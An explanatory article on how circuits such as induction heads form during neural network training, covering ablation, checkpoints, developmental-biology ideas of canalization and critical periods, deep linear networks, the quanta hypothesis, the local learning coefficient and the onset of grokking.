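# Tracking how circuits form during training to explain and steer final model behavior

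## Circuits, checkpoints and two ideas from developmental biology

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, and use an automatic method to adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs form during this training rather than being written by engineers. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these mechanisms, has mostly studied fully trained networks. A smaller body of work follows the mechanisms as they form. Its motivation comes largely from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. If harmful tendencies also form during training, it may help to catch them then.

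### Transformers and training loss

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position the model holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Two kinds of component do the work. An attention head moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, the head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for that position and every earlier one, and outputs the weighted sum

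$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that the head derives from the residual stream at position $j$. When $a_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that token $i$ attends to token $j$. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that still serves as a standard test case, has twelve layers with twelve heads in each, so 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers in all.

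The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training loss is the average of this loss over a large amount of text, and each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining, the long first phase, consists entirely of this prediction task. Post-training covers the later phases that shape the model into an assistant.

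### Circuits and the induction pattern

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The term relies on viewing the model as a graph, in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from one component to another that uses its output. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the model. *MechRL* (2026), a study of automated circuit discovery in GPT-2 small, uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons. Studies of training usually use heads and MLP layers.

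The best-known circuit completes a simple pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again, B is a good guess for what comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce that guess:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of B now carries a trace of A.
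2. When A occurs again, a head in a later layer matches the current token against these traces. The match is at B's position, so that position receives most of the attention.
3. The later head copies B into the output and so raises its probability.

The pair is called an induction circuit, and the later head is an induction head. Because the later head depends on the output of the earlier one, a standard transformer needs at least two layers to contain the circuit. The rule works for any A and B, so it is an algorithm rather than a stored table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads on sequences of random tokens that repeat once, where statistics from the training data can't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the probability of that following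 token (copying).

The effect also appears in ordinary prose. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with induction heads predicts the last token of "The Dursleys" well, because the phrase recurs in the passage. It predicts the first "Mrs Potter" less well than it did before the heads formed, because "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley" and the model now predicts a "D".

### Ablation

An attention pattern that looks like induction is only suggestive evidence of how a model works, as is a successful probe, a small classifier that reads some property out of the model's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, points out that such information may be present without the model using it. Ablation tests directly whether the model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's output or replaces it with something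 uninformative, then measures what changes. If removing a circuit damages the behavior it is supposed to produce, the model relies on that circuit for the behavior.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) provides a clean example. The researchers gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (weights), long sequences built from a few random tokens in several fixed orders. The same token had different successors in different orders, so the models had to use the surrounding context to predict the right one. All three learned to do this well from the context alone. The researchers then set the output of every induction head to zero. The two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance, while the largest model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly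 chosen other heads had little effect on any of the models. This control matters because removing enough of any network will eventually break it.

Ablation can also test the link between two components. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one head attended almost entirely to the preceding token, as the first step of the induction circuit requires. If this head only copied that token forward, removing it should have stopped an induction head in the next layer from finding successors. Saanum and colleagues found that, after the removal, the induction head still attended mostly to successors but had almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. The earlier head was evidently doing more than copying the preceding token.

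These experiments ask whether a circuit is necessary. Whether it is sufficient calls for the reverse procedure, in which the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Let $m$ be some measure of the behavior, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit running alone and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\emptyset)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\emptyset)]}$$

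where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If the whole model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.75. A companion measure, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that nothing outside it contributes.

Real circuits are rarely this neat. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a test that kept 79 named heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of all other heads at the query position. This circuit preserved about 60% of the effect. Adding 110 more heads made it outperform the intact model, partly because some of the heads still left out had been suppressing the effect. The larger circuit therefore helps explain what the model does but doesn't describe it exactly.

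The result also depends on what replaces the missing outputs. Common choices are zeros, the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation). *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats the standard criticisms that mean ablation can push the model into internal states unlike any that occur in normal operation, affect performance unpredictably, and erase variation that the model relies on. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit analysis, changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. A study of training should therefore use the same ablation throughout the run, because a difference caused by switching ablations may otherwise look like a change in the network.

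### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model, so every measurement described above can be applied to it. Repeating a measurement across checkpoints shows how a result, such as "the model's performance depends on these heads", changes over training. Olsson and colleagues obtained the *Harry Potter* comparison by subtracting one checkpoint's token-by-token scores from another's. Their whole analysis covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

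The emergence point on such a curve is the training step or token count at which a measured ability or circuit first crosses a stated threshold. Its precision is limited by how far apart the checkpoints are. If an ability is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, nobody can tell from those two checkpoints whether it developed over ten steps or nine hundred. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints for the models they trained to study this question, but had only 15 for their large models. They warn that when two events coincide on such a coarse timeline, the evidence that they are connected is weaker. The same caution applies to any reported phase transition, which is a change in behavior or internals that is abrupt relative to the length of training.

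Checkpoints also let a researcher resume training under altered conditions and compare the result with the original run. The two runs have the same history up to the checkpoint, so later differences come from the alteration or from chance. Resuming from the checkpoint several times can separate those causes.

### Canalization

Embryologists also study systems that assemble themselves, and two of their ideas can be turned into experiments on neural networks. In 1942, the British developmental biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced canalization, his proposal that natural selection has adjusted a developing organism's reactions to produce "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions".

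Waddington's picture for this was the epigenetic landscape. Navis recounts in *Epigenetic Landscape* that it first appeared in 1940 as a sketch of a river running down into a delta. The better-known version of 1957 shows a ball at the top of a slope furrowed by branching valleys. The ball is a cell, and each valley is a path toward one kind of tissue. When the ridges are high and steep, a ball pushed up the side of its valley rolls back. Where a valley forks, a small push can determine which branch the ball takes. A companion drawing shows the underside of the surface, with genes as pegs in the ground that pull on it through a web of strings. The shape of the landscape therefore depends on many genes acting together.

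The theory allowed for development to be more stable at some stages than at others. Waddington (1956), in *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System*, wrote that mildly disturbed development tends to return to its normal result, but he also described "epigenetic crises", stages at which slight disturbances may have large effects later. His evidence came largely from the wings of fruit flies. Changing one of a fly's two copies of a wing gene usually altered nothing visible, which is canalization. Heat shocks lasting a few hours, however, produced a given deformity only during a particular sensitive period. That period was usually close to when flies with the corresponding mutation began to look abnormal. Experimenters could thus locate the unstable stages of development by disturbing it at different times.

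Extreme disturbances can also exceed buffering and expose hidden variation, as Kadelka (2026) notes. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, the 2026 paper, also finds several mathematical definitions of canalization in current use, which overlap but are not equivalent. Saying that something "is canalized" means little without specifying the trait and the disturbance.

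If a neural network's training is canalized, runs with different seeds, or with small disturbances along the way, should produce similar models. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed tests whether different starting points lead to similar models, while disturbing a run midway tests whether it returns to its course, which is closer to the usual biological meaning of canalization. The opposite is path dependence, where the final model's behavior depends on the course its training took.

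"Alike" needs as careful a definition as "canalized". Two runs may reach equal loss with different circuits, or behave identically on familiar text but differ on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), so the prediction can hold for one of these traits and fail for another. Canalization in networks would also have a different origin than in embryos. Natural selection had millions of years to build the ridges that protect an embryo, but nothing comparable has shaped an individual training run, so any canalization in networks must come from the architecture, the data and the training method.

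### Critical periods

The classic evidence for critical periods comes from the neurobiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began studying visual development in kittens in the early 1960s. They sewed one eyelid shut, which blocked the sight of shapes but let in some light, and used the open eye as a control. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) summarizes the results. Kittens with one eye closed for the first three months of life were blind in that eye, although the eye itself showed no obvious defect. The change was in the visual cortex, where most cells responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The same procedure had no such effect in adult cats.

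Hubel and Wiesel varied the age at which they closed a kitten's eye to find when closure caused damage. Waiting until one month did not appreciably reduce the damage, waiting until two months did, and closure from four months onward had no detectable lasting effect. They called this window of susceptibility the critical period.

Later work on macaque monkeys measured how susceptibility to eye closure changed with age. It was highest for the first six weeks, then declined, and was gone by one and a half to two years. In the first weeks, a few days of closure were enough to cause a change, while in the second year any change took months. The effect could also be reversed only early in life. When the researchers opened the closed eye at three or six weeks and closed the other one, nearly all cortical cells switched to responding to the newly opened eye, but the same procedure at one year had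 no effect.

One monkey had an eye closed for only nine days, at three to four weeks of age, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. Its vision in that eye slowly recovered to a fairly good level, but most of the cortical cells Wiesel recorded still did not respond when the eye was stimulated. If a network's behavior partly recovered while an internal change remained, testing only its outputs would miss that change.

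If a network has a critical period, the same disturbance, such as a stretch of corrupted data or the temporary removal of a component, should do lasting harm at one time in training and little at another. A fair test holds the disturbance's size and length constant and varies only when it begins. It must also give every run the same amount of normal training afterward, because a run disturbed near the end has less time to recover and will look more damaged for that reason alone. The test can also be biased in the other direction. Engineers commonly shrink the weight updates as training proceeds, which weakens late disturbances whether or not the network itself has become less plastic.

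Neuroscientists still disagree about what defines such a window. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) reject the textbook view that the critical period in visual cortex "opens" about a week after the eyes do. They argue that the cortex is plastic from the start and that the critical period is defined only by its closing, which makes earlier changes permanent. They reserve the term "sensitive period" for longer windows of heightened learning whose effects later experience can still revise. This distinction also works well for neural networks. A network that is harmed more by early disruption than by later disruption, but recovers with further training, has shown sensitivity, and only a lasting deficit would count as evidence of a critical period.

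Canalization and critical periods are compatible, as Waddington's list of principles implied. A training run could recover from most disturbances and still pass through a few short stages in which a small intervention changes the outcome. The timing of an intervention would then matter a great deal. If training were strongly canalized throughout, small interventions at any stage would tend to have little lasting effect, and one closely observed run would be a good guide to all the others.

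### Explanation and steering

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form, change and stabilize during training. Its 2023 founding statement proposed organizing this research around phase transitions, in the hope of detecting dangerous capabilities or misaligned values as they form and, ideally, intervening to prevent them.

That hope combines two claims. The first is that the course of training can show people things about a model that are harder to learn from its final weights, even though those weights fully determine what the model computes. The second is that acting during training changes a model's behavior with less effort or more lasting effect than acting afterward. Kendiukhov treats the two as one when comparing the analysis of a finished model to an autopsy and arguing that developmental analysis allows prevention. But a history of training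 could explain a great deal about a model whose development nobody can usefully redirect, and a change to the training data could permanently improve behavior without anyone knowing which circuits it affected.

The claims also need different evidence. To show that tracking circuits helps explain the final model, researchers would have to learn something about that model from its checkpoints that they would have missed, or found only with far more effort, by studying the last checkpoint alone. To show that tracking helps steer the model, they would have to compare an intervention during training with the best available intervention on the finished model, using similar resources for each, and check whether each effect survives further training.

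## Why learning might proceed in stages

Following a circuit through training is most useful if the circuit forms during a short, identifiable part of the run. Theorists have found several reasons to expect learning to happen in stages, some from networks simple enough to solve exactly and others from statistics. But gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, changes weights in small steps and could just as well improve everything gradually. The theories differ considerably in how much of their reasoning applies to language models.

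### Deep linear networks

The simplest network that learns in stages is a linear one, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. One such layer can compute anything that two can, because the product of two matrices is itself a matrix. But two layers learn differently from one, and *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how.

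They first split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links a group of inputs to a group of outputs that vary together, and has a strength $s$ (a singular value, in the language of linear algebra) that is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern separately, using one number $a$ in the first layer and one number $b$ in the second. The product $ab$ is the strength the network currently gives the pattern, and training should bring it to $s$. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

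$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The growth of $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the growth of $b$ is proportional to $a$. When both are close to zero, neither can grow quickly, so the loss stays on a plateau. As they grow, each speeds up the other, and the pattern appears in a rush. Growth stops when $ab$ reaches $s$.

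If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

Suppose $u$ starts at $u_0 = 10^{-6}$. A pattern of strength 2 is half learned after about 3.6 units of time, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes only 1.1 units. A pattern of strength 0.5 is half learned after about 13 units. Starting from $10^{-12}$ would roughly double the wait for the stronger pattern, to 7.1 units, but leave the length of its rise unchanged. Smaller initial weights therefore make the jump look more sudden relative to the plateau before it. A single-layer network has no such multiplication, so it half learns every pattern after about 0.7 units, regardless of strength, and its learning curves have no plateau.

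When a network has many patterns to learn, it passes close to a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some direction. It learns another pattern each time it escapes a saddle, and theorists call this process saddle-to-saddle learning.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the equations to a small dataset about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger $s$ and the network learns it first. They proved that the network learns broad categories before fine ones whenever the data have a tree-like structure. The equations also predict temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises, because the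 network has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but has not yet learned how they differ. The estimate later falls, although the data never change. A behavior that is growing at one checkpoint may therefore be absent from the finished model.

These solutions assume that the network sees all its data at every step. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch and so adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise mainly changes the timing of learning. A six-layer linear network learned five patterns from strongest to weakest with or without noise, but noise slowed it down. The noise along each pattern also peaked before the network had fully learned that pattern, so in principle it could help predict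 what the network is about to learn.

The theory predicts only partial canalization. The data fix the order of the patterns, so runs with different seeds should learn the same things in the same order. But the data determine the hidden layer's layout only up to a rotation, which depends on the initial weights. Two runs could therefore match in behavior at every stage even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other.

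It is uncertain how much of this applies to transformers. Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on one of their tasks and got similar curves, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the task. The stages also require small initial weights. Large ones can put a network in the lazy regime, where the initial weights largely determine how its outputs will evolve. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have established saddle-to-saddle learning for linear networks and, with particular training data, for two-layer nonlinear networks, but no proof yet covers the whole of training in deeper networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a solvable case that builds intuition about harder ones. Researchers have also used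 deep linear networks in this way to study critical periods.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

A language model could learn in discrete steps even though its training loss usually falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the quanta hypothesis, which holds that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Under this hypothesis, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the usefulness of quanta falls off in the right way, the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

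The required fall-off is a power law. Let the $k$-th most useful quantum matter for a fraction $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of predictions, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and suppose that every missing quantum costs the same amount of loss wherever it is needed. A network that has learned the first $m$ quanta then still has the excess loss

$$L_m - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>m} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \propto m^{-\alpha}$$

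where $L_\infty$ is the loss with every quantum learned. If each quantum also takes up a fixed number of parameters, excess loss falls as the same power of model size. Language models do show power laws of this form. In the Pythia models, an open family whose developers released many checkpoints, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, which means that doubling the parameters cut the loss by roughly 6%.

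They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a long string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this smoothing with 64 similar tasks. The average loss fell over a period 22.6 times longer than the loss on a typical single task did.

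Minniti and colleagues also revised the rule for which quantum a network learns first. They gave each quantum a priority of $p/\kappa$, where $p$ is the share of examples that need it and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. For example, a network might find $x^8$ hard to learn directly but easy once it can square a number. They tested this with pairs of tasks in which the "child" task could reuse the answer to its "parent". When child examples were only slightly more common than parent examples (a ratio of 1.1), the network learned the parents first. At a ratio of 5, it learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents, even though the functions to be learned were the same. So changing the data mixture can change the order in which a network learns tasks, and perhaps also how it solves them.

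Language models fit the hypothesis less well. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, some showed a single abrupt drop in loss, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, much as many traits depend on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model instead, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time rather than slowing down as the remaining skills get rarer. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quanta model, deriving from it a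 formula for how model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit performance.

A smooth training loss is poor evidence that nothing abrupt is happening. A model could acquire a rarely used skill in a few hundred steps without visibly changing the average loss. Researchers need a test for that skill to see it, so they have to suspect in advance that it might appear. Even then, as Minniti and colleagues point out, a sudden improvement on a task doesn't show whether the network gained one reusable computation or several partial ones at the same time.

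### The local learning coefficient and free energy

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains stages by a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In this theory, a solution is simpler when its weights can vary more freely without raising the loss.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures this freedom. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take trained weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case

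$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Two examples with two weights each illustrate the exponent $\lambda$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a round bowl, then $\lambda = 1$, and halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ halves the volume. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the volume. Either weight can move freely as long as the other is zero, so good solutions take up much more room. In a model with $d$ weights that the data determine completely, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Neural networks usually have much lower values, because the data leave many directions free.

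The LLC matters for learning because of its role in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It begins with a probability distribution over all possible settings (the prior) and raises the probability of those that predict the data well, which gives the posterior. To compare two kinds of solution, one adds up the posterior probability in the region around each. The negative logarithm of this total, apart from a constant shared by all regions, is the region's free energy. For large $n$ it is approximately

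$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the average loss at the solution. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A solution can therefore win by being accurate (low $L$) or by being simple (low $\lambda$). If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC wins.

When two solutions differ in both loss and LLC, the favored one can change as data accumulate, because $nL$ grows faster than $\lambda \log n$. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower than a simple one, but an LLC 90 higher. Its $nL$ term is then $0.001n$ lower than the simple solution's, and its $\lambda \log n$ term is $90 \ln n$ higher.

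| Data points ($n$) | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher LLC | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,036 | simple |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,243 | simple |
| 1,264,500 | 1,264.5 | 1,264.5 | neither |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,306 | complex |

The switch happens where $n = 90{,}000 \ln n$, near $n$ = 1.26 million. It is sharp because these differences are logarithms of odds. Around the crossing, about 10,000 more data points, less than 1% of the total, shift the odds from 100 to 1 against the complex solution to 100 to 1 in its favor. This is a phase transition in the strict Bayesian sense, in which most of the posterior probability moves from one region of weights to another. The calculation ignores smaller terms in the formula and random variation in the data, which would both blur the exact point.

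Trained networks sometimes behave in a similar way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related trade-off by treating learning as data compression, where a more complex model is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. On partly synthetic data, networks trained on increasingly large datasets moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features, through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. Each dataset size had its own training run, so the result concerns the amount of data and doesn't show what happens during a single run.

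### Estimating the LLC and defining susceptibilities

Nobody can compute the volume $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by sampling:

1. Start from the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take many small steps, each of which combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back toward $w^*$, and random noise. The procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
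3. Record the loss at the weights visited, and average it.
4. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n/\log n$.

In symbols,

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\,\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the training data and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled weights. With a million data points and an average rise in loss of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. A simple solution gives a low value because the noise can push its weights around without doing much harm.

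Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true LLCs are known. They also applied it to an image classifier, where higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not show this difference because it reached zero in most runs. No one knows the true LLC of such a classifier, so only comparisons between similar models are meaningful. The definition also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training generally is not at a minimum. Researchers have still used changes in the estimate to mark stages of training in small language models.

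The LLC gives one number for a whole model or component, without any indication of what the component does. Susceptibilities add a connection to the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a susceptibility as the rate at which the average of some measured quantity $\phi$, taken over the posterior, changes when a small fraction $h$ of the training data is replaced by data of another kind. They prove that this equals a negative covariance:

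$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi \rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \Delta L\right]$$

Here $\langle \phi \rangle_h$ is the average of $\phi$ under the altered data, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The minus sign appears because adding the new data makes weights that do badly on it less probable. If $\phi$ tends to be high at those weights, its average falls. Estimating the covariance requires only samples drawn under the original data, so researchers can predict the response to new data without training on it.

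To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary, and measure how $\phi$ responds when the data shift toward a single token in a single context. After they subtract the average response over tokens, a negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. They take a negative value as a sign that the head supports predicting that token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses that prediction. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the resulting table of heads and tokens separated the induction heads from the others. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) invert this calculation to choose training data that should produce a desired internal change.

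### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

The main objection to this account is that engineers don't train networks by Bayesian inference. In the free-energy formula, $n$ is the number of data points, and the posterior at each $n$ takes account of every possible setting of the weights. A training run follows a single path through those settings, and training time is the number of steps. When the posterior switches to a new solution, gradient descent still has to reach that solution through small, mostly downhill moves, and may arrive late or never. Wang and Murfet, whose method depends on a correspondence between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, call that correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

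Theorists have tried to derive that correspondence from the noise in SGD. With a constant learning rate, SGD ends up bouncing around near an optimum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose the settings so that the bouncing approximates samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which the match would hold, which is that the noise is equally strong in all directions and doesn't change from place to place. Real SGD noise varies in both ways. Corlouer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along directions in which the loss is flat. This difference matters because flat directions are what lower the LLC.

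The best evidence for the theory is experimental. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a small network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Each run stopped once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how it labeled 100 test images and treated each distinct set of 100 labels as a different function. About $10^{30}$ such functions are possible. They compared how often SGD found each function with its estimated Bayesian probability. The two typically agreed to within a factor of ten, and the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability in both cases. Other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD gave broadly similar results.

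So SGD often ends up where a Bayesian learner would, at least for small networks on tasks with only two possible answers. Mingard and colleagues calculated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer and its settings. Two other limits matter more for studying circuits. The comparison covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether SGD passes through solutions in the order that free energy predicts. And two networks that label 100 images identically count as the same function even if their internal mechanisms are completely different.

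A more modest reply is that the LLC could be a useful measurement of a checkpoint even if free energy were a bad guide to the path of training. The LLC is a property of the loss around a given set of weights, however training reached them. Supporting this reply would require evidence that changes in the geometry accompany changes in what the network's components do.

### Geometry tested against a known circuit

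Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for that evidence in Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers. The model's task was to close nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )". The final model chose the right closing bracket about 60% of the time when there were four bracket types. They used ablation and related interventions, without any geometry, to identify 26 components that carry out the task in five stages, from reading each bracket to choosing the one that closes it. Removing the information that some of these components store about currently open brackets cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size barely changed it.

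They then measured the geometry around all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints. Their main measure, the Fisher trace, reflects how quickly the model's predictions change when a component's weights move slightly, averaged over directions of movement. It largely determines the LLC estimate as long as the sampled weights stay very close to the trained ones. For each component, they tested whether the Fisher trace and the effect of ablating that component changed together from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

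Most of this agreement reflects the geometry and the ablation effects rising and falling together throughout the model, rather than anything specific to individual components. Ji and colleagues found that each component's Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the median ablation effect across the whole model, almost the same as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26. A small component-specific signal remained for 82% of components.

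Other measures were more specific to each component. One was how strongly the predictions respond to a slight rescaling of a component's output. It tracked ablation almost perfectly (0.97) and the model-wide trend very little. But rescaling an output is itself a small intervention, so the close match with a larger intervention is unsurprising. Another was a count of how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure. It was also fairly specific to each component, but its changes were almost unrelated to changes in ablation effect for the 26 circuit components (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged.

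The study also casts doubt on LLC estimates for components of large models. With standard settings, the sampling procedure moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. The theory requires an estimate to describe the immediate surroundings of the trained model, and estimates made this way don't. When the sampler was restricted enough to preserve the predictions, its results reflected only the prior.

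These results support only a weak version of some researchers' hope that geometry can signal when a new mechanism is forming. A change in one component's Fisher trace is more likely to reflect a shift in the whole model than a new role for that component. Redundancy could also hide a mechanism. Pythia-1B's eight first-layer heads back one another up, and their combined Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). The correlations compare changes over the same interval, so they don't show that geometry gives advance warning. The measurements also used bracket sequences throughout, so someone had to know which behavior to look for. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked components much as ablation did on these artificial sequences (0.64), but the agreement fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural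 text.

For now, a sudden change in geometry is a reasonable cue to save checkpoints more often and run ablations on them. It can't identify which circuit is forming, and a circuit may be forming even when there is no such change.

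## Grokking and the slow change before a sudden jump

A circuit can form over thousands of training steps while a model's test results stay flat. The best-documented example is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but begins to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Researchers have decoded the circuit responsible in one such network, so they can compare the circuit's growth with the network's behavior.

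### Delayed generalization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the first report in *Grokking*. They trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. (Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so 9 modulo 7 is 2.) Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations alone. It trained on half the table and was tested on the other half.

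In the division run, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The delay was longer with less training data. On another task, with 25–30% of the table available for training, each further cut of 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to training. But the division run used no weight decay, which later became a problem for some explanations of grokking.

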